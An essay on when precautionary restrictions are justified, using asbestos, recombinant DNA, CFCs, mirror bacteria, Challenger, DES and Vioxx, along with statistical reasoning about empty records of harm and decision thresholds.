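Doctors had documented the harm from asbestos by the start of the twentieth century, so a demand for documented harm can't explain the delay in restricting it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported on the sharp, glass-like particles in asbestos dust. In 1900 the London physician Montague Murray examined the body of an asbestos worker and found severely scarred lungs. The man had told Murray that he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government committee in 1906.

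Britain didn't carry out a proper survey of asbestos workers until the late 1920s, when government inspectors found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 they examined. The rules that followed in 1931 controlled dust in factories but did little for the builders and shipyard workers who cut asbestos up. Researchers established a link with lung cancer in 1955 and with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. The mesothelioma cases included people who had only lived near South African mines. The disease usually takes decades to appear, and it still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain, which banned its last permitted type of asbestos in 1999.

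The American EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on almost all asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. The agency estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives, depending on the method of counting, and cost $450 million to $800 million. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos is dangerous, but the Toxic Substances Control Act, as it then stood, required the least burdensome measure that would deal with the risk. They found that the agency had not properly considered anything milder than a ban. It had also not studied whether substitutes might be worse, for instance by making car brakes less reliable.

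The judges objected particularly to the quarter-billion-dollar cost of banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings. They noted that over the same thirteen years, toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans as the agency expected those bans to save.

This complaint was reasonable for each product considered separately, and the ruling may have led to fewer deaths than its critics suppose. American use of asbestos had already fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 55,000 in 1989, partly because injured workers had sued the manufacturers, and it kept falling. The larger mistake was the failure to restrict asbestos decades earlier, since most of the people who would die from it had already breathed in the fibres by 1991.

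The EPA tried again to ban asbestos after Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, though it gave some chlorine manufacturers up to twelve years to stop using it. Industry groups challenged the rule. In 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan within weeks. The rule doesn't require anyone to remove the asbestos already in American buildings.

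### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and another biologist who heard about the plan asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on putting DNA from animal viruses into them.

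Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but as far as anyone knows scientists kept to it for the eight months or so that it lasted. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in 1976 and required the researchers it funded to follow them.

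The guidelines allowed experiments that tested the danger. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, and in 1979 they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other researchers found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. NIH relaxed the guidelines in steps and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Americans with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982.

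James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it and thought the danger was imaginary. He had some good arguments. Nobody had shown a plausible way for the weakened bacteria to start an epidemic, and the guidelines were sometimes stricter for a fragment of a tumour virus than the ordinary rules were for the whole virus. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a British germ-warfare laboratory to find secure enough facilities, and contamination ruined its experiment there. The company Genentech succeeded first, using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover.

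Berg continued to defend the pause. He thought the scientists had earned public trust by raising the alarm themselves, and that legislators might otherwise have imposed much harsher restrictions. This is hard to test but plausible, since the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976 anyway.

The pause and the guidelines should be judged separately. The pause delayed a few kinds of experiment for eight months, a small sacrifice when the people who understood the subject best couldn't rule out disaster. Watson's complaints apply mainly to the strictest parts of the guidelines, which held up research on cancer viruses for years. The bacteria proved harmless, but that doesn't settle whether caution was sensible in 1974, because the decision has to be judged by what was known then.

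### CFCs

CFCs seemed ideal because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that the gases would therefore last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up in a later reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

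Nobody had measured any loss of ozone when the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Sweden and a few other countries did the same around that time. DuPont, a CFC manufacturer, had said it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a hazard, much as Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol, but the United States didn't wait for such evidence. Sprays accounted for roughly half of American CFC use and were easy to give up, because manufacturers could switch to butane or a hand pump.

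Limits on refrigerants, foams and solvents would have cost more, and governments mostly left those uses alone. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC production would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. World production of CFCs began to rise again.

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this, because modellers had left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice clouds. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs, before scientists had firmly established that their chlorine caused the loss. Governments later agreed to phase them out completely. A United Nations scientific panel expects Antarctic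 ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

CFCs are the best case for acting on a theory, because the theory was sound and the first restriction was cheap. But governments restricted the uses that were expensive to replace only after damage had been measured. The damage found in 1985 was a hole in the ozone layer rather than a recorded case of skin cancer, so it would not have met a strict requirement for documented harm to people.

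### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life builds its proteins only from left-handed amino acids and its DNA only from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has built one, so there can be no documented harm from it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* about the dangers of these cells, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural cells. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and enzymes have to fit the molecules they break down. The scientists argued that a mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without meeting much resistance, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect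 it. If it escaped and spread, it might be impossible to remove. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders not support attempts to do so.

Their evidence comes from known mechanisms and from tests showing that enzymes struggle to break down mirror molecules. The least certain step is whether the bacterium would find enough to eat, since much of its food would have the wrong handedness. The scientists answered that ordinary bacteria can grow on some nutrients that have no handedness. Nobody could fully test the prediction without building the organism, and the first human trial posed the same difficulty for cloning.

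The call would forbid very little that people now want. Drug researchers are interested in mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make those without a living mirror cell, and the scientists didn't ask them to stop. The case therefore comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for avoiding the worst outcome, one of which is that people care relatively little about the gains they give up. The harder disagreement is over intermediate steps. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could make useful drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

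When the scientists published their warning, they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. A UNESCO bioethics committee has since recommended a global moratorium. As of 2026, no treaty prohibits making one, and restraint depends mainly on researchers and the bodies that fund them. That was also true of recombinant DNA in 1974. But Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause of months and expected to resume, whereas the scientists who oppose mirror bacteria would be content if nobody ever made one.

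### Counting false alarms

People choose cases like these to make a point, so the cases can't show how often early warnings are right. The European Environment Agency's two "Late lessons" volumes have the same weakness. The 2001 volume covered fourteen well-known hazards, and the 2013 volume added twenty case studies, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. A presentation from CHE (2013) lists the questions for each study, such as when the first plausible warning came and how societies responded. Someone who starts from a known disaster and looks for a warning will usually find one. To learn how reliable warnings are, researchers would also have to count warnings of harm that never occurred.

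The 2013 volume included five stories that PreventionWeb describes as showing the benefits of a quick response. But most of the cases in both volumes are missed harms, as the European Environment Agency acknowledged. While preparing the first volume, its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautionary measures that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

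Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. Their count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched books, articles and websites for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few books critical of regulation.

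They then checked each case against two conditions. A regulator had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later science had to show with at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the science, they looked first to international reviews, then to national ones, and to individual journal articles only if there were no reviews. Only four cases met both conditions.

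| Classification | Cases | Why it counted that way | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Too little evidence to be confident of safety | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Regulators took no action | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Critics overlooked another danger | Nuclear power |
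| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one risk could raise another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk was not real | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms led to restrictions on a technology. The other two led to costly precautions that promoted one instead. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return as badly as the year before. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at an army base, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came.

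The other two cases fit the usual complaint about over-regulation. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it gave rats bladder cancer. Most scientists now think the mechanism that caused cancer in the rats doesn't operate in humans. In 1968 American regulators withdrew approval of irradiated bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. Reviewers for the World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe, and the FDA began approving more uses in 1983. Hansen and Tickner think both decisions were reasonable at the time, which seems right.

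### What the count leaves out

Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 alleged ones. Because the list includes only restrictions that someone had called false alarms, it can't show what share of all restrictions were mistaken. Of the 32 cases they classed as either a real risk or a false alarm, one in eight was a false alarm. Another 32 cases are undecided, and if all of those risks turned out to be imaginary, the number of false alarms would rise to 36.

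Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but criticized the criteria. He argued that many highly uncertain risks were classed as "real" even though nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, regulators often assume deliberately high exposures as a precaution, such as children swallowing contaminated soil. Cox objected that the researchers treated such assumptions as evidence of real danger. If he is right, their method would have missed some false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and say they set out their criteria openly so that others could try.

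A restriction can also be excessive when the risk is real. The list correctly classes asbestos in schools as a real risk, but workers who tore out undisturbed asbestos could release more fibres than if they had left it in place. Hansen and Tickner asked whether the risk existed, while the judges in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* were troubled by a separate question, whether a restriction was worth its cost.

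Their definition also leaves out alarms that had an effect without regulation, such as the one over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Studies did not support the claim, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients thirty years later. Leaving out such cases makes sense in a study of regulation, but it means that the count understates the harm from mistaken fears.

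The most basic problem is that restrictions usually prevent people from gathering the evidence that would show them to be mistaken. A company that drops a drug after worrying laboratory results never learns whether the drug would have hurt anyone. Maynard used this example in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the agency's 2001 volume, to ask how anyone could identify false alarms. Researchers can therefore expect to find few proven false alarms, whether or not regulators raise many.

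Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced", which goes well beyond their evidence. They themselves suggest that false alarms may be rare because regulators have worked so hard to avoid them, and have missed more harms as a result. That is quite likely, given how much proof American law required from the EPA. If so, the figure describes regulators who demanded strong evidence, and a government that acted on weaker evidence should expect more false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, but Congress removed saccharin's warning label only in 2000, and the FDA took about fifteen years to start approving irradiated food again.

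The chapter does show that many of the examples on critics' long lists of regulatory false alarms were real hazards, including second-hand smoke and damage to the ozone layer. Such a list is therefore poor evidence that precaution is usually unwarranted unless its entries have been checked.

People sometimes discover that an alarm was false because another country didn't share it. In the 1970s, American patients waited years longer than British ones for several beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, partly because some of the drugs had caused tumours in laboratory animals. British doctors kept prescribing them, and large trials later showed that beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack. Beta-blockers are not among the 88 cases.

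## What does an empty record of harm show?

Large trials eventually settled the question about beta-blockers. Most new technologies never get such a trial, so people argue from the absence of recorded harm. In a 2015 essay for the computing association USENIX, the security specialist Dan Geer imagined a member of the public answering predictions of a digital catastrophe with "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now".

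An empty record of harm is a reasonable argument that a technology is safe if any real harm would probably have been documented by now. The more likely it is that harm would still be hidden or unrecorded, the weaker the argument.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator thinks a new solvent has a 20 per cent chance of doing serious harm, and after some years nobody has recorded any. Out of a thousand solvents with that chance of harm, 200 would be harmful and 800 harmless. If each harmful solvent had a 95 per cent chance of having its harm recorded by now, investigators would have caught 190 of them and missed 10. Those 10 and the 800 harmless ones would all have empty records, so the chance that a solvent with an empty record is harmful is 10 in 810, down from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent.

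Now suppose the chance of a solvent's harm being on record was only 30 per cent. Investigators would have caught 60 harmful solvents and missed 140. Of the 940 solvents with empty records, 140, or about 15 per cent, would be harmful, so the regulator should be nearly as worried as before.

If *h* is the starting chance that a product is harmful and *d* is the chance that real harm would be on record by now, the chance that the product is harmful given an empty record is *h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*). This assumes that nobody wrongly records harm from a harmless product.

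| Chance that real harm would be on record | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 4% | 15% | 41% |
| 60% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

The top row applies to human cloning and mirror bacteria. No human clone or mirror cell is known to exist, so the empty record shouldn't change anyone's mind.

The starting figure is a judgement, and opponents will often disagree about it. They are more likely to agree on *d*, because they can investigate how long an injury takes to appear, who would notice it and whether anyone has looked. Whether a remaining chance of 15 per cent justifies a restriction depends on what people stand to lose.

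### The rule of three

If a product has been used *n* times without harm, and the uses are independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk per use is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 harmless uses, the risk could still be as high as 1 per cent.

To see why, suppose the risk is exactly 1 per cent. Each use then has a 0.99 chance of going well, so the chance of 300 in a row going well is 0.99^300, or about one in twenty. A larger risk would produce such a clean record less often. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule for *n* above 30. At the time, surgeons were claiming that no patient had died in their series of keyhole operations.

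Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a case involving contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. An old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8 per cent, twelve times that of the old one. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients with no serious reactions to conclude from the count alone that the new agent was no worse.

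The upper bound isn't a good guess at the actual risk, though. Winkler and colleagues assumed that the new agent would probably resemble the old one, with the same risk on average and a 95 per cent chance that the risk was below 0.75 per cent. After 167 clean patients, their best estimate was 0.022 per cent, with an upper bound of 0.11 per cent. Much of that reassurance comes from the old agent's history. A technology without a close predecessor has no such history, which makes the starting assumption much harder to defend.

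Using the upper bound as an estimate seems cautious, but it can also understate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If Smith had used the rule of three's upper bound as the rate of false positives, he would have put the chance that Casey was ill at 1.8 per cent. With a lower, more realistic rate, the chance was 5.3 per cent.

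### Challenger

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at around 1 in 100.

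The successful flights were almost no help in choosing between those estimates. A run of 24 successes was nearly certain if the managers were right, and still 79 per cent likely if the engineers were.

Even a much larger risk could have produced the same record. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of shuttle flights to estimate the risk at each stage, and found that it did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's estimate of the risk on the first flight as 1 in 12. At that level of risk, NASA had about one chance in eight of completing 24 flights safely.

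The record also contained near misses. The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, but gas eroded a ring on the second flight, in 1981, and damaged rings on many later flights. Before the last launch, officials noted that the erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. He argued that the crack means the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing, so the uncracked part should not be called a safety factor.

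The night before Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage and saw no pattern. They had left out the flights without damage, which the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) included. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. The flights without damage were therefore good evidence that launching in the cold was dangerous.

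*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites *Challenger* as a system whose empirical record looked good until disaster struck, and warns policymakers against a "myopic focus on empirical evidence" about AI. The example supports the narrower point that people can misjudge the evidence they have. There was plenty of empirical evidence of danger, and several engineers had written memos about it, but the managers gave too much weight to the successful landings and too little to the damaged O-rings.

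### When clean uses prove less than they seem to

The rule of three assumes that past and future uses involve the same product under similar conditions. NASA's flights did not meet that assumption, because the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C) and *Challenger* took off in near-freezing weather.

The boosters had changed too. Before each flight, technicians pressurised the joints to check that the rings would seal. NASA raised the test pressure in 1983 and again in 1985, and the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings. According to the Rogers Commission, the share of flights with ring problems in the nozzle joint rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent after the first increase, and was 88 per cent after the second. The combined record of all 24 flights therefore included flights made when the boosters were safer. When a company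 updates a product every few weeks, most of the product's record likewise comes from versions that people no longer use.

A technology may also fail in many places at once. Many programs written in the 1970s and 1980s stored the year as two digits. They ran for decades without trouble, but that record was no evidence that they would work on 1 January 2000, when every unrepaired copy could go wrong at the same time. If a thousand banks run the same program on an unusual date, they provide only one test of how it handles that date.

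When a disaster is very rare, nobody can collect enough uses without harm to confirm how rare it is. To confirm the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 successful launches, or one a day for more than 800 years. The same problem arises with nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study, an American risk assessment from 1975, predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation. To confirm that from experience, engineers would have needed some 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. By Benjamin and colleagues' count, the world had three meltdown accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, roughly four times the predicted rate. They think only Fukushima arose from a risk that analysts already knew about.

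Near misses are useful evidence because they are more common than disasters. Feynman pointed out that if the risk of losing a shuttle was appreciable, a reasonable number of flights would show problems and near failures first. An inspector who looks carefully for near misses and finds none has learned more than one who notes only that no disaster has happened. But looking for near misses does not help with disasters that come without warning.

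### Latency

For most products, nobody counts safe uses, and the record depends on what patients, doctors and officials happen to notice. For a harm to be recorded, an injury has to appear, someone has to trace it to the product, and someone has to report it. If the chances of these steps are 60, 70 and 70 per cent, the chance that the harm is on record is only 29 per cent (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7), close to the weaker case in the solvent example.

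Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, shows how long an injury can take to appear. American doctors began giving it to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight patients, aged 15 to 22, with a vaginal cancer almost unknown in women so young. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 women without the cancer. That year the FDA warned doctors not to give DES to pregnant women. Researchers later estimated that about one in a thousand exposed daughters would develop the cancer.

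A doctor in 1950 could have examined every woman who had taken DES, and every newborn, and found none of these cancers, because the daughters were still children. Thousands of clean cases would not have shown whether DES caused this harm. The number of people who have used a product is therefore a poor guide to latent harm unless enough of them have used it, or lived after exposure to it, long enough for the harm to appear.

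### Attribution

Herbst needed only eight patients because the disease was so rare. DES probably also caused breast cancer in some of the mothers, which was much harder to detect because breast cancer is common. In 1984 E. Robert Greenberg and colleagues compared about 3,000 women who had taken DES while pregnant with about 3,000 who had not. They found 134 cases a year per 100,000 women in the first group and 93 in the second. Some other difference between the groups might explain part of the gap. Even if DES caused all of it, about seven in ten of the cancers in the first group would have happened anyway, and doctors could not have told which ones.

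A doctor with a thousand patients is unlikely to notice if a product raises the yearly number of heart attacks among them from ten to eleven, because the number varies by more than that from year to year. Researchers with records on a million users might easily notice the same 10% increase, if they can find a million similar people who don't use the product.

The choice of comparison group can also hide harm, as it did in Kehoe's work on lead. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. In a large trial the next year, patients taking it had more heart attacks than patients taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. In a later trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans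 had taken it. Their doctors had seen many of the heart attacks, but few had reason to blame the drug because heart attacks are common.

### Under-reporting

Even when a doctor suspects a drug, the report may never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, used 37 studies from 12 countries to compare the reactions that researchers found by searching intensively with those reported to the ordinary voluntary system. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions had gone unreported. For studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85 per cent. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still call under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems.

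Even if 94 per cent of reactions to a harmful drug go unreported, the chance that its record is empty falls as reactions accumulate. If each reaction independently has a 6 per cent chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is 46 per cent after ten reactions and 95 per cent after fifty. Under-reporting is therefore more likely to make a widespread harm look rarer than to hide it completely. It can hide a harm completely when few people have been injured, or when every doctor has the same reason not to report, such as never having suspected the drug. Databases of AI incidents also depend on somebody noticing an event and reporting it.

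The public record can show less harm than the maker's own files. *Side effects are under-reported in peer reviewed journals* (Wise, 2016) describes a review by Su Golder and colleagues of 28 studies that compared published articles with unpublished material on the same trials. Adverse events appeared in a median of 46 per cent of the published documents and 95 per cent of the unpublished ones. Someone who searched only the journals could easily have concluded that no injuries had occurred when they had only gone unreported.

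### Disasters that leave no observers

If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who consults the record will find no such catastrophe, however likely one was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. They argued that people who use the Earth's past to estimate the rate of enormous asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions will tend to underestimate it, because they can only live on a planet that has escaped the worst ones. In terms of the solvent example, *d* is zero, and the empty record doesn't change the probability.

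The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). A story by another philosopher, John Leslie, illustrates the difficulty with it. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and every one of them misses. He could never have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Survival is more likely if the danger is small, so someone who survives has some evidence that it was small.

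Defenders of the shadow can answer that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas an ancient asteroid could have prevented humans from evolving at all. That difference may matter for asteroids, but it matters less for a new technology, because the people judging it were alive before anyone used it. Their survival is some evidence of safety, though often not much. If each year counts as an independent trial, eighty years of nuclear weapons without human extinction put the upper bound on the risk of extinction at nearly 4 per cent a year. Smaller nuclear accidents and false warnings of attack are better evidence because they leave witnesses.

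### Can anything refute a claim of hidden harm?

A sceptic may object that a critic who can explain away every empty record of harm has made a claim that no evidence could refute. If no injuries have appeared, the critic says they are latent. If years pass and the record is still empty, the critic says that nobody has traced the injuries or reported them.

This is a fair objection to a critic who says only that harm might be hidden. To answer it, the critic has to say what would reveal the harm and by when. Researchers can test the claim that DES may cause cancer in the daughters by their early twenties, for example. If the suspected risk is one in a thousand, and doctors follow 3,000 exposed daughters to the age of 25 without finding a case, the rule of three puts the risk at no more than about one in a thousand. A larger study could rule out that level of risk more firmly. The critic could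 also state in advance how *d* will grow, for instance from 30 per cent after five years to 95 per cent after twenty-five. Someone who initially put the chance of harm at 20 per cent should then lower it to 15 per cent after five years with no recorded harm, and to 1 per cent after twenty-five.

British scientists worked in roughly this way on variant CJD, a fatal brain disease that people probably caught by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". Millions had eaten the beef, and nobody knew how long the illness took to develop. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated that the deaths so far were consistent with a total of between 63 and 136,000 cases. Deaths peaked at 28 that year and then fell, whereas a very large epidemic would have caused many more in the following years. By 2003 the same group had cut its upper limit to several hundred further deaths, and Britain has recorded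 178 deaths in all.

Some scientists still think a second, smaller wave is possible among people whose genes may delay the disease, and one patient with such genes died in 2016. This revised prediction is legitimate because it specifies who would fall ill and has a biological basis. A critic who only postpones the predicted date each time it passes has been wrong each time, and people should trust the next date less.

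Someone who cites an empty record in a product's favour has to say who looked for injuries, for how long, and how many they would have found if the product were dangerous. Often only the company has the data to answer. A critic who has named a fair test but can't get the data to run it has met the sceptic's objection. The empty record remains weak evidence of safety until somebody runs the test.

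## How strong must the evidence be, and does irreversible harm change it?

In the solvent example, the regulator had no injuries on record but was unlikely to have found any that had occurred, so there was still a 15 per cent chance that the solvent was harmful. Whether that chance justifies a restriction depends on how bad it would be to restrict a safe solvent compared with allowing a harmful one.

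### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a technology is harmful. Let *C* be the net loss from restricting a harmless technology, and *L* the net loss from allowing a harmful one. A government that restricts the technology makes a mistake only if it is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. A government that allows it makes a mistake only if it is harmful, so its expected loss is *pL*. Restricting is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which works out as:

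*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 3, the government should restrict when the probability of harm is above 25 per cent. If *L* is 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. A 15 per cent chance of harm is enough if allowing a harmful solvent would be at least six times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

The law professor John Kaplan derived a rule of this form for trials in 1968, and it fits the legal standards of proof fairly well. "More likely than not" is the right standard when the two mistakes are equally bad, as Burger thought they roughly were in a dispute over money. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Lawyers often put "clear and convincing", Conko's standard for keeping a product off the market, at around 75 per cent. That threshold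 makes sense if losing a harmless product is about three times as bad as selling a harmful one, which might be true of a promising heart drug but is hard to believe of a new food dye.

Because *L* is a net loss, it includes only the damage that the restriction would prevent. Suppose a harmful product would do 99 units of damage, but a ban would prevent only a tenth of it because people would buy the product abroad. Then *L* is 9.9, and the threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

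| Measure | *C* | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that averts a loss of 3 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Ban that averts a loss of 99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Ban that averts a tenth of 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 9% |
| Warning label that averts a tenth of 99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.1% |

Cheap measures therefore need less evidence than bans, provided they do some good. No amount of evidence would justify a label that nobody reads, because it would avert no harm. The label in the table is worth having if there is a 0.5 per cent chance of harm, when even the fully effective ban is not. Once the label is available, the ban is worth choosing only if its extra benefit exceeds its extra cost. It costs 0.99 more than the label and averts 89.1 more harm, so the government should prefer it only when the probability of harm is above 1.1 per cent.

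Documented harm matters in this calculation because it raises *p*. If *p* is already above the threshold, a government that waits for an injury is making a mistake. The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are, though, and people disagree about all of them. It also adds up losses as if it didn't matter who bears them. A family living beside the solvent factory may reasonably object to having its illness weighed against the owner's profits.

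### What waiting is worth

The government can often wait and decide later instead of deciding once and for all. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied projects that nobody can undo, such as building on a wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such an activity to some extent. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, they have a reason to leave it alone for now, because they can still build on it later. Economists call the advantage of keeping that choice open "quasi-option value", or often just option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

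Suppose a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it produces a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, it produces no benefit and causes a single irreversible loss of 100 as soon as people adopt it.

If people adopt the technology now, they have a 90 per cent chance of gaining 20 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. The expected value of adopting now is therefore 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

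Now suppose people wait one period while scientists find out whether the technology is safe. If it is safe, people adopt it and gain 10. If it is dangerous, they don't adopt it. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, slightly more than adopting now, because people give up a period's benefits, worth 9 on average, to avoid an expected loss of 10.

If people can discover the danger only by using the technology, they gain nothing by waiting. At the start of the second period they know no more than before, and only one period of benefits remains. Adopting then would have an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so they would refuse again and end up with 0. They would have done better to adopt at the start.

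A small trial may solve this problem. Suppose people use the technology at 1 per cent of full scale in the first period, and this reveals whether it is safe. The trial is worth 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01. In the second period people adopt the technology if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The total is 8.99, almost as good as learning the truth without the trial's small loss.

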